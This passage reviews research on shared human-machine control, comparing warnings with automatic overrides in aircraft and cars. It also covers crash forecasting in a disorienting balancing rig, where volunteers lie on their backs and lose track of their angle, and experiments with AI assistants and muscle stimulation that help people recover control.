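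- almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has failed;
- in between, it depends on the circumstances.

The cost rule helps explain the pattern. At low speed, plenty of runway remains, so the pilot's s_h is close to the machine's s_m and the pilot's wider view of the situation is worth the delay. Just before V1, a second of hesitation can cause an overrun.

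Inagaki also concluded in the original 2000 paper that conventional warning displays don't reduce accidents from rejected takeoffs. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and the pilot has to work out which applies under pressure. For the pilot to keep authority at all times, the display would have to show the instruction itself, "Go" or "Abort". When Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested improved displays in 1999, people still decided less accurately than when authority passed between them and the automation.

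AIN's *Should Pilots Rethink Go/No-Go Decision* (2015) reports figures on aborted takeoffs from a US Federal Aviation Administration training aid, which covers about 430 million takeoffs from 1958 to 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000, about one in 3,000, and 97 of those aborts ended in a fatal accident or serious damage. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new*, a trade article, cites a study in which almost half of all high-speed aborts were the wrong decision, and attributes these errors to pilots' difficulty recognising when an aircraft can't fly.

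Only 21% of the 97 serious overruns involved an engine failure, so an automatic system that monitored only engines would not have suited most of them unless it also stopped pilots from aborting for other reasons. To do that, it would need much better information about tyres, birds and control surfaces.

### Authority that passes without consent

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, extend the argument to cars. Their first case is a driver who doesn't brake although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The computer has to detect the danger and also notice that the driver isn't responding. A warning then works only if the driver acts on it:

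P(warning averts accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver acts on warning)

P(braking averts accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning averts 66% of accidents and automatic braking averts 94%. The same judgement triggers both, so they raise false alarms equally often. A false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, but a false emergency stop may get the car hit from behind.

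Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that action always prevents more accidents than a warning. This follows from their assumptions, because the second formula is the first with one factor removed, and that factor can't exceed 1. They assume that the brakes work as intended whenever the computer applies them, and they don't account for the harm of false braking. The formulas show only that s_m is at least as large as s_h for braking, and whether the machine should brake still depends on p and c.

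More careful monitoring tends to favour letting the machine act instead of warning the driver. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to have the computer collect data for longer before it makes a forecast. An automatic brake can still work after some of that delay, but a warned driver has less time left to react.

In the second case, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder ("soft protection"), or ignore the steering input for a while ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it blocks a safe lane change that soft protection would still have allowed.

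Detecting intent is the weak point. The computer can reliably detect whether a driver is pressing the brake, but to predict a lane change it has to rely on hints such as more frequent glances at the mirror. Some of its mistakes are harmless, though. If it silently blocks a lane change that the driver never meant to make, the driver won't push against the block or notice it. The driver would hear an unneeded warning every time, so a limit on commands can have a lower c than a warning.

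In Inagaki's simulator studies, drivers accepted a machine that braked for them but resisted one that blocked their steering (hard protection), although the two interventions are much alike mathematically. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people accept a machine doing something they failed to do, but resist it when it stops them from doing what they want.

Either way, the machine takes control without the driver's consent. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this is hard to reconcile with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. It also breaks the principle of human-centred automation, under which the person must keep final authority over the machine. They argue that this principle shouldn't hold in every situation.

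### The case for final human authority

The best argument for the principle is that the person may have information the monitor lacks. A driver may swerve toward a barrier because a child has run into the road, and a monitor that tracks only lane position will classify the swerve as an error. The cost rule doesn't remove this objection, because it uses an average p over all alarms, and the true p may be close to zero when a deliberate action sets off the alarm.

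Soft protection is one response, since a driver with a good reason can override it by pushing harder. That works if pushing hard is a sign of having a good reason. But a disoriented pilot also pushes hard, with complete conviction and in the wrong direction. Soft protection fails these pilots when they need it, and a monitor would need separate evidence of disorientation to justify a hard limit.

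The machine can also change the person's command as little as possible. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) first compute the set of states from which some permitted command can keep the system safe despite disturbances up to a known size. At each step, their controller passes on the user's command if it keeps the next state inside that set, and otherwise picks the closest command that does. In a simulated task with 66 participants, the method reduced workload and improved trust, perceived control and performance. These results are encouraging, but the controller had a map of the unsafe regions and a model of the system, and false interventions arise mostly when a monitor lacks one or the other.

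The opposing argument is that people with final authority often can't use it. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that a person with enough spare attention to instruct an aid could probably do the task without one. In a laboratory study that Inagaki cites, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to. This counts against any aid that waits for the person to ask, including the straight-and-level mode that pilots proposed.

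If there is time, the machine can warn the operator before it takes control. Inagaki describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that gives a "pull-up" warning and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. The pilot's inaction is evidence that the system should take over, because a pilot who knew better than the system would probably have done something. In the balancing rig, waiting for that evidence would use up half the warning time the forecast provides.

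In other cases, it's hard to think of anything the person could know that would justify the command. In 1995 a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded to a ground warning by applying maximum thrust but left the speed brakes extended. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, since he can hardly imagine a reason to use both at once. The value of c for such an override is therefore close to zero.

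Another objection is that the machine itself may be faulty. If the computer has authority, the operator has to watch it constantly, which adds work. A fault can also corrupt the measurements that determine how much authority the machine gets. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, study systems that adjust their help to the pilot's workload. Faulty help changes how the aircraft moves, which changes the measured workload, and the system may then keep allowing the faulty help. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a related danger, with fixed authority and faulty sensor data. They propose simulating the pilot flying without help, taking the workload limits from that simulation and keeping the real aircraft close to it. The assistance can always be switched off. In simulations of an F-16, this method maintained the limits under four severe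 faults.

That is a good answer for a competent pilot. But Uzun and Yildiz assume the pilot and aircraft are stable together without help, and they justify this by the pilot's training. If the pilot doesn't know which way is up, switching off the assistance isn't a safe fallback, and a model of that pilot flying alone would be a poor standard for the aircraft's behavior.

### Who answers for the outcome

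Giving a human final authority seems at least to settle who is responsible. If a machine takes control and someone dies, the driver can blame the car, and the manufacturer can say the driver was in charge. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible in such cases, and concentrates on the difficult ones, where nobody foresaw the harm.

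Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority on paper doesn't make a person responsible for something they had no time to prevent. If a warning arrives 500 ms before the point of no return and the pilot needs a second to respond, leaving the decision to the pilot only determines who gets the blame. The designer made the decision that mattered by choosing to rely on a warning. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes rules under which the people who design, develop and deploy a system share responsibility for it. Each party can still blame the others, so the objection remains a reason to settle liability and arrange to record the machine's actions before anyone puts it into service, but it doesn't show that a warning would have been safer.

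### Skill loss under assistance

People who rarely control a process get worse at controlling it. Inagaki lists loss of manual skill, weaker vigilance and poorer awareness of the situation among the effects of automation that always runs at a high level. In the cost rule, s_h therefore falls over time. Override then looks increasingly better than a warning, partly because earlier overrides have weakened the person's ability to respond. L may also grow if the person can no longer cope when the automation fails.

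Drivers are likely to lose more skill the more often an override acts, because they get less practice. A system that takes control for two seconds a year removes almost no practice, but one that constantly blends its steering with the driver's removes a lot. With constant blending, the driver may also be unable to tell which corrections were their own.

Assistance can also be designed to build skill. In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues estimate how much better a learner would do in each situation with help than without it. Where the gap is small, the situation is too easy or too hard to teach anything. Their system steers the learner toward situations with a large gap, then gives less help there so the learner can see the results of their own actions. In simulated racing and parallel parking, with 60 participants in all, unassisted skill improved up to seven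 times as much as with ordinary blended control. Participants also had half as many collisions as when they practised alone.

These were learners, so the results don't show whether the method would preserve an experienced pilot's skill over years of routine flying. "Up to seven times" is also the best case. The method needs room for mistakes, which is available in a simulator but not in an aircraft close to its point of no return. For emergency overrides, the practical version is probably to train people regularly with the override switched off and to remeasure s_h, since a value from before the system entered service will overstate what people can still do.

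## Forecasting crashes in a laboratory balancing task

A designer choosing between a warning and an override needs to know how often the forecast is right and how many failures are still preventable when it arrives. Wang and colleagues estimated both for the balancing rig, using only recordings from three of their laboratory's earlier studies of how disoriented people learn to balance.

### What the volunteers did

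The 34 volunteers, 20 years old on average, lay on their backs while the rig turned them left and right, like the hand of a clock lying on a table. They never tilted relative to gravity, so the gravity sensors in the inner ear and the pressure of the seat gave them no sense of their angle. They could still feel rotation, but Lackner (2021), one of Wang's co-authors, writes in the review *The Importance of Being in Touch* that the nervous system fails to add those sensations up into a position, and people soon lose track of where they are and which way they are moving.

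Ninety per cent of the volunteers reported disorientation. The recordings of all 34 show the typical drift, in which the chair swings back and forth while gradually moving toward one of the limits. Ordinary practice doesn't seem to help. Lackner describes volunteers who spent a day balancing upright, where they could feel their tilt, and then did no better lying down than people who had never tried.

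Each person completed 40 trials over two days, balancing for up to 100 seconds in each. When the chair reached 60 degrees, the rig disabled the joystick and returned them to the centre at 5 degrees per second.

Skill varied widely. Vimal, Zheng and colleagues (2020) sorted the same 34 people into three groups by proficiency in *Characterizing Individual Differences in a Dynamic Stabilization Task Using Machine Learning*. The least proficient relied on large, stereotyped joystick movements, and some people got worse with practice. Poor balancers also account for more of the crashes, so any percentage of "all crashes" describes them better than it describes good balancers.

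### The network and its rivals

Wang and colleagues cut the recordings into 21,469 episodes, which are stretches of balancing without a crash. There must have been fewer crashes than episodes. A reset from 60 degrees takes 12 seconds, so 1,360 trials of at most 150 seconds each could contain at most about 17,000 crashes, even with no time spent balancing.

The network received the chair's angle, its speed, the joystick position and a yes/no marker for a wrong push, which is one that drives the chair further in the direction it is already leaning and moving. The researchers chose one-second windows because people typically make one or two full joystick movements in that time, but windows of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds worked about as well.

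The researchers compared seven kinds of model. The four recurrent networks, which process the data in time order and retain information from one instant to the next, did best. The researchers chose a stacked gated recurrent unit, in which a second recurrent layer takes the output of the first as its input. It performed about as well as the closest alternative and took less time to train.

When the researchers set the simplest model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to catch 95% of the crash windows, only 3 to 5% of its alarms were correct. Comparing the networks with this model is hardly fair. The chair can crash to the left or to the right, so large positive and negative angles are equally dangerous, but a weighted sum treats them as opposites. A formula using the size of the combined angle and speed, as in the pendulum mathematics, would have been a fairer comparison. The results therefore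 don't establish that the task needs deep learning.

### Why 800 milliseconds

At 800 ms, the network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.99, meaning that it would score a random crash window as more dangerous than a random harmless one 99% of the time. Yet at the threshold where it caught 95% of crash windows (recall), only 54% of the windows it flagged were crash windows (precision).

The precision is so much lower because crash windows are rare. The failed linear model's precision gives a rough upper limit on their share of the data, because a model that guesses at random has a precision equal to that share. If the linear model did no worse than guessing, crash windows made up at most about 5% of the data.

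Precision fell from 92% at a lead time of 300 ms to 35% at 1,000 ms. The loss of skill is larger than this drop, because more windows are labeled "crash" at longer lead times, which by itself makes an alarm more likely to be correct.

Wang and colleagues wanted the longest possible lead time and chose 800 ms to summarize what the network could do. They relied on judgement and did not calculate the consequences of misses and false alarms. They report good AUC values for lead times up to 1,500 ms, so 800 ms is not a threshold in the network's performance.

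### How many crashes are still preventable

The researchers checked whether recovery was still possible from the chair's angle and speed 800 ms before every crash, and then at later moments.

| Time since the forecast | Time left until the crash | Crashes still preventable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 800 ms | 80.7% |
| 200 ms | 600 ms | 55.4% |
| 400 ms | 400 ms | 30.3% |
| 600 ms | 200 ms | 8.5% |
| 800 ms | 0 ms | 0% |

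The table also shows that half of the crashes had passed the point of no return by roughly 560 ms before the crash. Each error grows faster and faster, but different crashes reach the point of no return at different times. As a result, the preventable share falls almost steadily, by about 12 percentage points for every 100 ms over the first 600 ms.

The share of crashes a pilot could prevent therefore depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. Interpolating from the table gives about 49% for a pilot who responds in 250 ms and about 19% for one who needs 500 ms. Wang and colleagues base their 400 ms on a 2005 experiment by Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes, whose participants pointed a joystick at visible targets. If the blindfolded volunteers in the balancing task had needed 100 ms longer, the benefit of a warning would have shrunk by a third.

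Both headline figures are also slightly too high for a working system, because they assume that the network flags every crash exactly 800 ms ahead and that computing takes no time. At 95% recall, the network misses an average of 40 ms out of each 800, and computing takes another 30 ms. If the missed time comes at the start of the interval, the table gives about 72% for a machine that acts at once and 23% for a pilot who takes 400 ms, so the gap between them stays at roughly 50 points.

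### The crashes that the network missed

Even at 95% recall, the network missed more than 46% of the crash windows in which the chair had stayed near the balance point. After 67.5% of the missed windows, the volunteer made a wrong push within 800 ms. This happened after 33.6% of the correctly flagged windows, since the decisive mistake had usually already happened.

Wang and colleagues attribute these wrong pushes to disorientation, which is plausible. But a wrong push also followed 53.9% of the windows that the network correctly classified as harmless. Because harmless windows are so common, most wrong pushes must end without a crash, and a machine that took over after every one would interrupt people constantly.

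The network can still raise an alarm after missing a crash in one window, because the rig records about 50 times a second and the wrong push soon appears in the data. But the later alarm leaves less time to respond. The delay is unfortunate because crashes that begin near balance should be the easiest to prevent. If the reported acceleration limit is right, even the strongest wrong push takes about 0.82 seconds to carry a motionless chair from the balance point to 60 degrees, and a prompt correction would work for most of that time.

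### Testing the case for a takeover

Wang and colleagues concede that low precision and slow human reactions make their network unsuitable where only a person controls the vehicle. They suggest that an AI could take temporary control, and point out that precision reaches 92% with a shorter lead time of 400 ms.

However, according to their table, only 30.3% of crashes are still preventable at that point, the same share that a pilot could prevent by responding to the 800 ms forecast in 400 ms. Acting on the shorter forecast would cause far fewer false alarms, but it would give up the entire speed advantage that was supposed to justify the takeover.

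The table below combines the two sets of results. The last column is calculated from the recall and precision. For example, in the 800 ms before a crash, the network correctly signals danger 95% of the time, or for 0.76 seconds. At 54% precision, it also produces 0.64 seconds of false alarm per crash.

| Lead time | Precision at 95% recall | Crashes preventable by immediate action | False alarm time per crash |
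|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 92% | 30% | 0.03 s |
| 600 ms | 76% | 55% | 0.18 s |
| 800 ms | 54% | 81% | 0.64 s |

The 92% may slightly overstate the network's precision. When the researchers cross-validated it on ten different slices of the training data, average precision was 92% at 300 ms and 76% at 600 ms. Interpolating between these figures suggests about 87% at 400 ms.

On these numbers, 600 ms looks like a better starting point for a takeover than 400 ms. It nearly doubles the share of crashes that can be prevented, and false alarms still total less than a fifth of a second per crash. Moving to 800 ms would prevent another 25 crashes in every 100. By the expected-cost rule, that is worthwhile only if the additional 0.46 seconds of false alarm per crash does less harm than a quarter of a crash.

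That damage is hard to judge because precision is counted per window. The 0.64 seconds could be a single burst, causing one needless takeover per crash, or, at 50 windows per second, 32 separate one-window alarms. A designer could suppress these brief alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the machine acts, but each extra window delays the takeover by 20 ms and lowers the share of preventable crashes by about 2.5 percentage points.

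Some of the false alarms also occur when the volunteer is in real danger of crashing. At a lead time of 800 ms, an alarm 850 ms before a crash counts as false. Wang and colleagues found that false alarms cluster at large angles and high speeds, so many of the others are presumably near misses in which the volunteer recovered in time. A takeover in those cases might do little harm. The researchers plan to add a detector for dangerous angles and speeds, and expect it to raise precision. Part of that gain would come from counting alarms about danger as correct, whether or not a crash follows. That part wouldn't reduce the number of times the machine takes control from someone who was about to recover.

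### Whether the recoverable limit also applies to a machine

The 80.7% figure depends on the assumption that the point of no return is the same for a machine as for a person. That assumption would be wrong if the laboratory had set that point based on human reaction time.

The earlier papers suggest that the limits don't allow for human reaction time. In the 2020 paper, Vimal and colleagues call the limits "empirically determined" and define them as the states from which joystick deflections cannot lead to recovery. Lackner describes them as the point where joystick commands can no longer keep the chair within 60 degrees. Both definitions concern only what the joystick can do, so a machine that sends commands through the same joystick channel would face the same limits, or nearly the same. If the laboratory worked out the limits from recoveries that people actually managed, a machine with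 perfect aim might do slightly better.

The rig's acceleration cap gives an independent check. The 2020 paper reports the same caps as Wang and colleagues; of the three papers, only Vimal and colleagues' 2026 paper reverses the figures. Suppose the chair is 20 degrees from balance and moving outward at 120 degrees per second. At the maximum deceleration of 180 degrees/s², it needs 40 degrees to stop, which is exactly the distance left before it crashes. If it is moving any faster, it will crash whether a person or a machine is in control.

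A machine with direct access to the motors could avoid this limit, because the cap is only a setting. In a spacecraft, the limit would depend on the thrusters. The percentages in the table therefore apply only to this rig with these settings.

A further difficulty for the takeover proposal is that a machine programmed with the recoverable limit, and able to measure the chair's angle and speed, has little need to forecast crashes. Every trial starts at the balance point, so the chair has to cross the limit before it can crash. The machine could leave the volunteer in control until the chair was almost at the limit, and then push back at full strength. It would have to allow for the 30 ms that the rig takes to respond to the joystick, plus a small reserve in case the volunteer pushes the wrong way in the meantime. In principle this would prevent nearly all the crashes, including the 19% that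 were already unrecoverable 800 ms before the crash.

Wang and colleagues argue that their method is useful because it needs no knowledge of the pendulum and could therefore be applied to other disorienting conditions, such as a helicopter drifting in a cloud of dust. This is a reasonable argument for using a network as a warning system. But without knowing how the vehicle moves, nobody can calculate its point of no return, so it would be hard to tell whether a takeover came in time.

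### What a live test could change

The calculation ends at the moment of intervention and does not test the takeover itself. *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (2024) describes later work that added AI assistance to this task.

A live system would also have to hand control back, and the person would still be disoriented. If crash windows make up at most 5% of the data, the volunteers crashed at most about once every 20 seconds of balancing. A two-second takeover might only postpone the crash. A takeover that lasts until the person is reoriented is closer to an autopilot, and a false alarm would do much more harm.

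The network may also perform worse on new people. The researchers split the data by episode, using 19,322 episodes for training and 2,147 for testing, with no episode contributing to both sets. Volunteers supplied an average of 631 episodes each, so unless the researchers also kept people apart, almost everyone will have appeared in both sets, and the network could have learned their personal habits. Those habits are distinctive enough that by the second of ten blocks of trials, Vimal and colleagues could predict with 80% accuracy which skill group a person would end up in. Testing the network on people excluded from the training data would have better shown how it would cope with an unfamiliar pilot.

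The problem is worse for astronauts, because researchers can't let them crash a few thousand times to gather data. Wang and colleagues propose training future versions on milder signs of trouble, such as wrong pushes and high speeds. The 54% precision might not carry over to a network trained without examples of crashes.

### Forecasting the fall of a stick

Debnath and colleagues' forecasts for a pole balanced on the fingertip reach up to 2.35 seconds ahead, almost three times as far. They use much less human data, with 28 recordings from one novice, who kept the pole up for an average of 31 seconds, and 14 from another, who averaged 22 seconds.

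Training the network on those recordings alone failed. With the shortest lead time, accuracy was 55% for one person and 54% for the other, and each test set had only two recordings. The researchers therefore built a mathematical model of a person balancing a pole, with a reaction delay of 0.23 seconds and an inability to detect very small angles. They adjusted it until the simulated person dropped the pole about as often as each novice did. They then trained the network on thousands of simulated trials and refined it on the real ones, which improved accuracy on human data by roughly 10 to 18%. Ten thousand simulated trials worked no better than one thousand, so more simulation of the same kind probably won't help. The researchers point to differences between the simulated and real movements as a possible reason.

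In one respect their lead time is more meaningful than the 800 ms from the rig. They measured it to the moment when the person lost control, which they defined by the largest angle from which that person had ever kept the pole up. That is close to a point of no return, whereas the 60-degree boundary in the rig lies well beyond it. They also threw away the last 0.75 seconds before the loss of control, so a correct forecast always leaves at least that long. In the rig, a correct alarm can come an instant before the crash. (The maximum is less certain, because the 0.75 seconds and the longest setting of 1.5 seconds add up to 2.25 seconds, not 2.35.)

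So if the forecasts were reliable, a person might have time to act on them. The reported 60–70% is far from reliable, given that the test data were evenly balanced. Suppose the network correctly classifies 70% of the windows before a fall and 70% of the harmless ones, and that 5% of windows precede a fall, as in ordinary balancing. Then only 11% of its alarms would be correct. On evenly balanced data, the rig's network would have a precision of at least 95% at 800 ms.

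## Experiments that cue the person and experiments that act first

The recordings from the balancing rig show how little time a warned pilot would have, but nobody in them received a warning. Other experiments have tested help on people directly. Some cue the person and leave the response to them, which shows how much of a warning people can use. Others start the response before the person's hand moves, to recover part of the reaction time.

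### Vibrations that show which way is up

In 2023 the laboratory with the balancing rig tested whether vibration on the skin could supply the sense of angle that people lose when they balance lying down. Volunteers wore four small vibrators on each arm, spaced from shoulder to wrist. When the chair leaned to one side, the vibrators on that side switched on one after another, at 1, 7, 15 and 31 degrees.

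These cues involve no forecast, but they can come earlier than one. According to the pendulum equation, with the rig's cap on acceleration, a chair toppling from near the balance point passes 1 degree about 1.3 seconds before it reaches the crash boundary at 60 degrees, and 7 degrees about 0.7 seconds before. The last vibrator comes on at 31 degrees, when only about a quarter of a second remains, so the cues are useful only to people who respond to small leans.

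An alarm set to go off at 1 degree would nearly always be false, because the chair leans that far most of the time. That matters less for a cue that only shows where the chair is and leaves people to judge whether they need to act.

Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. They all balanced upright on the first day, when they could feel gravity, and lying down on the second. One group had the vibrators on both days. Another had the vibrators plus special training on the first day, in which the computer moved the balance point 5 to 30 degrees away from the vertical. In most of those trials, they weren't told where it was and had to find it by following the vibrations and disregarding their sense of gravity. The third group did the same training without vibrators.

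The table shows how widely the chair's angle varied (its standard deviation, in degrees). A lower number means steadier balancing.

| Group | Upright, end of day 1 | Lying down, trials 1–4 | Lying down, trials 13–16 | Lying down, vibrators off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9.1 | 22.3 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| Vibrators only | 7.2 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 19.3 |
| Vibrators and training | 4.7 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 15.0 |

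In the first four trials lying down, the training-only group crashed 2.5 times as often as the group with vibrators only and nearly seven times as often as the group with both. The difference in crashes between the two groups with vibrators was not statistically significant, so the evidence for the training comes from other measures. By trials 13–16, the group with both was steadier and slower, used smaller joystick movements and made fewer pushes in the wrong direction.

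When the laboratory switched the vibrators off for the last four trials, neither group that had used them did significantly better or worse than the training-only group. The vibrators hadn't made people dependent, but they also hadn't taught people to balance without them. (With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.)

Ninety per cent of the people with vibrators felt that their own sense of position conflicted with the vibrations. They still trusted the device: average trust was 84% in one group and 92% in the other, and it didn't fall when they lay down. So these volunteers knew they were disoriented and believed a correct cue, but balanced worse lying down than upright. Training didn't remove the conflict, but it seems to have helped them act despite it. Participants also said that the vibrations didn't convey the danger they had felt near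 the boundary when upright.

This is a problem for any warning to a disoriented pilot. Believing an alarm may not be enough if every sense contradicts it, though designers usually worry about whether people will believe it. The experiment didn't measure reaction times, so it can't show how much longer people take to act on a cue that contradicts what they feel.

### Arrows triggered by a crash forecast

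*Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* describes an attempt to turn Wang and colleagues' network into live advice. Sheikh Mannan, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, and his co-authors replaced the chair with an on-screen pendulum that follows the same equation. The pendulum looks like a disc of dots rolling from side to side. Half of the dots jump at random, which hides the angle but not the motion, and people drift and crash much as they do in the chair. An arrow shows them which way to push.

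Because the network raises so many false alarms, the researchers let it trigger an arrow only when it estimated the probability of a crash at above 80% and the pendulum was more than 12 degrees from balance. Beyond 15 degrees, the arrow appeared whatever the network predicted, so the forecast could make a difference only between 12 and 15 degrees. A pendulum toppling from near balance crosses those 3 degrees in about 0.07 seconds, and one starting from rest at 12 degrees takes about 0.21 seconds. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the value of forecasting, although it does test advice.

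The arrows also come late, leaving people much less time to react than the vibrators did. An uncorrected fall from near balance takes just under half a second to get from 15 degrees to the boundary at 60, so a person who needs 400 ms to push will start when the pendulum has almost crashed.

#### What the simulated pilots did

The researchers first tested more than 20 assistants on six simulated pilots, which were neural networks trained to imitate good, middling and poor human balancers. Each simulated pilot had an 80% chance of accepting a suggestion, and it carried out those it accepted after about 0.4 seconds.

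The 80% and the 0.4 seconds are both assumptions. The 80% comes from research on other tasks, because nobody had measured how often people follow advice in this one. The paper describes 0.4 seconds as a fast reaction time for an average person but much slower than a trained pilot's, citing Binias and colleagues for the pilot. Yet even the fastest person in Binias and colleagues' button-pressing test had a median reaction time of 0.41 seconds.

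The table shows the total crashes for all six simulated pilots, each of which balanced for 90 seconds per condition. SAC and DDPG are standard algorithms for learning by trial and error.

| Assistant | How it learned | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 123 |
| SAC-AIRL | Trial and error, with goals inferred from good human balancers | 37 |
| SAC | Trial and error | 48 |
| DDPG | Trial and error | 55 |
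| MLP | Imitating people of all skill levels | 91 |
| LSTM | Imitating good balancers | 125 |

The best assistant cut crashes by 70% despite the 0.4-second delay. It also reduced the pendulum's typical speed for all six pilots, so it probably worked by calming the swings, which meant fewer dangerous falls began. Slow advice is more promising for this than for last-moment rescues.

The assistant that imitated good balancers reduced crashes for two of the six simulated pilots and increased them for the other four, and the total number of crashes did not fall. A network that copies people also copies habits such as swinging back and forth, and advice based on those habits reaches the pilot 0.4 seconds late.

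#### What real people did

Twenty people then tried the five assistants in two sessions about a week apart. They followed about 44% of the suggestions, and the researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the person pushed in the arrow's direction within 450 ms. That figure could be too high, because it includes pushes that people would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out slower responses to the advice. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to acceptance, the 70% reduction in crashes simulated at 80% acceptance would fall to just under 40% at 44% acceptance.

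In the first session, the assistants that had learned by trial and error reduced crashes more than the imitators. In the second session, after the researchers retrained the assistants on data from people who disagreed with them, this difference often disappeared or reversed. Each comparison used four people per assistant and 90 seconds of balancing per condition, which is far too little data to rank the assistants reliably.

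The paper concludes that certain assistants improved human performance, but one of its own tests casts doubt on this. The researchers combined crashes, distance from balance, wrong pushes and recoveries into a single score. In the second session, people did not score significantly better with the original assistants than alone (p = 0.37). The researchers ran this test to check that people weren't simply getting better with practice, and the null result reassured them. But one of the two conditions included the AI's advice, so the test also measured whether the advice helped. It doesn't show that the advice was useless, because pooling all five assistants could hide a good one among bad ones.

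### Good advice that people don't trust

People reported less trust in the assistants that helped the simulated pilots most. In the second session, four of the eight people who used an imitator reported high trust in it, compared with none of the eight who used the original SAC-AIRL or DDPG assistant.

One likely reason is that the trial-and-error assistants balance in an unfamiliar way, making long, continuous pushes, while skilled people make small, intermittent ones. When people watched an assistant balance and used the joystick to show it what to do, they disagreed with DDPG an average of 132 times and with each imitator an average of 28 times.

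Trust also didn't predict whether people followed the advice. They followed DDPG most often, at 53%, and the MLP imitator least, at 32%. They followed the retrained assistants slightly less often than the originals, although 70% preferred the retrained version and only 15% the original. They used the retrained version last, so familiarity may explain some of that preference. A trust survey is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do in the half-second after a warning.

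The gap could still matter over months of use, when people have far more reason to switch off an assistant they distrust than they do in 90 seconds on a screen.

### Just-in-time help in a flight simulator

*Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026) tested similar help in a simulated aircraft. Twenty-six people had to fly through a series of waypoints in order without hitting the ground. They controlled only roll and pitch, and the speed was fixed. Each condition lasted five minutes, and a crash restarted the course.

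In the first session, participants flew in three conditions: unassisted, with an arrow pointing to the next waypoint, and with a "ghost plane" that showed the manoeuvres an AI pilot would make. Seven to ten days later they flew unassisted again, and then with a retrained ghost plane that was always visible in one condition and shown "just in time" in the other. The order of the assisted conditions varied between participants.

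The just-in-time version appeared when a network estimated at least a 30% chance of a crash within the next 0.5 seconds, or when the waypoint had been out of the pilot's view for 30 seconds. Mannan chose the low threshold to avoid missing crashes, accepting more false alarms. This is the opposite of the choice in the pendulum study, where the threshold was 80%.

| Help | Change in waypoints collected | Change in crashes | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
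|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Significant increase | Not significant | 5.5 |
| Ghost plane | Not significant | Not significant | 3.7 |
| Retrained ghost plane, always visible | Not significant | Not significant | 3.4 |
| Retrained ghost plane, just in time | Not significant | Not significant | 4.0 |

None of the four kinds of help significantly reduced crashes. Mannan predicted that just-in-time help would lead to fewer crashes than constant help, but found no significant difference between the two in crashes or waypoints.

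This is unsurprising for the crash alarms, given their timing. The forecast looks at most 0.5 seconds ahead, so if a person needs 0.4 seconds to react, the aircraft has at most 0.1 seconds to pull out of its dive. The person also has to see the ghost plane, compare its attitude with that of their own plane and work out how to match it, which must take longer than following an arrow. Showing the help for longer before a crash would have been a fairer test of whether timing matters.

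About 84% of participants nevertheless preferred just-in-time help. Several called the constant ghost plane a distraction, and participants trusted the just-in-time version significantly more. Mannan counts these preferences as support for the timing hypothesis, but that hypothesis was about crashes, and the preferences only show that people preferred brief interruptions. They still matter because people may keep a less intrusive system switched on.

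With the arrow and both constant ghost planes, participants spent significantly more of the flight with the stick pushed close to its limit. The increase was not significant with just-in-time help, which may have avoided this drawback. The original ghost plane also led people to spend more time upside down. However, all four kinds of help kept people on a steadier course toward the waypoints.

The effect of the ghost plane seemed to depend on skill. Mannan sorted the participants into ten novices, twelve intermediates and four experts by how they flew alone. The intermediates gained most from the ghost plane, while the experts often did worse with it. The statistical test used can't reach the usual significance threshold with only four people, so the experts' result isn't established. But it fits the idea that a good pilot loses more by attending to unnecessary help.

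The study had only enough participants to detect a large effect, so it may have missed a modest reduction in crashes. It also didn't deliberately disorient participants, who could see the aircraft from behind and an artificial horizon in the corner of the screen. The null result applies to an ordinary, difficult flying task. Disoriented pilots might gain more from the help or find it harder to use.

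Another open question is whether an arrow is the right kind of cue. Mannan notes that people react faster to sounds than to sights, but may be slow to understand spoken instructions under pressure. Vision could also be the wrong channel for someone whose eyes and inner ear already give conflicting signals. Nobody has yet compared arrows, sounds and vibrations that convey the same information in these tasks.

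### Moving the muscle before the person does

If people respond too slowly to a cue, a device can make the movement start sooner. Electrical muscle stimulation does this by passing a current through the skin to make the muscle contract. But according to *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019), people whom such a device moves in advance lose their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their consequences.

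The same three researchers found that timing can preserve some of that feeling. In *Demonstrating preemptive reaction*, Nishida, Kasahara and Lopes (2019) report that stimulating the muscle 160 ms after a visual signal made people react 80 ms sooner while they kept a sense of agency. Wang and colleagues put a simple reaction at about 250 ms, so reacting 80 ms sooner would mean responding at about 170 ms, just after the stimulation. By then the person has presumably already begun to respond, and the device only speeds up the movement.

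This limits how much time stimulation can save while still letting people feel in control. A device that fired at the same moment as the signal could save more time, but the person would move before forming any intention to move.

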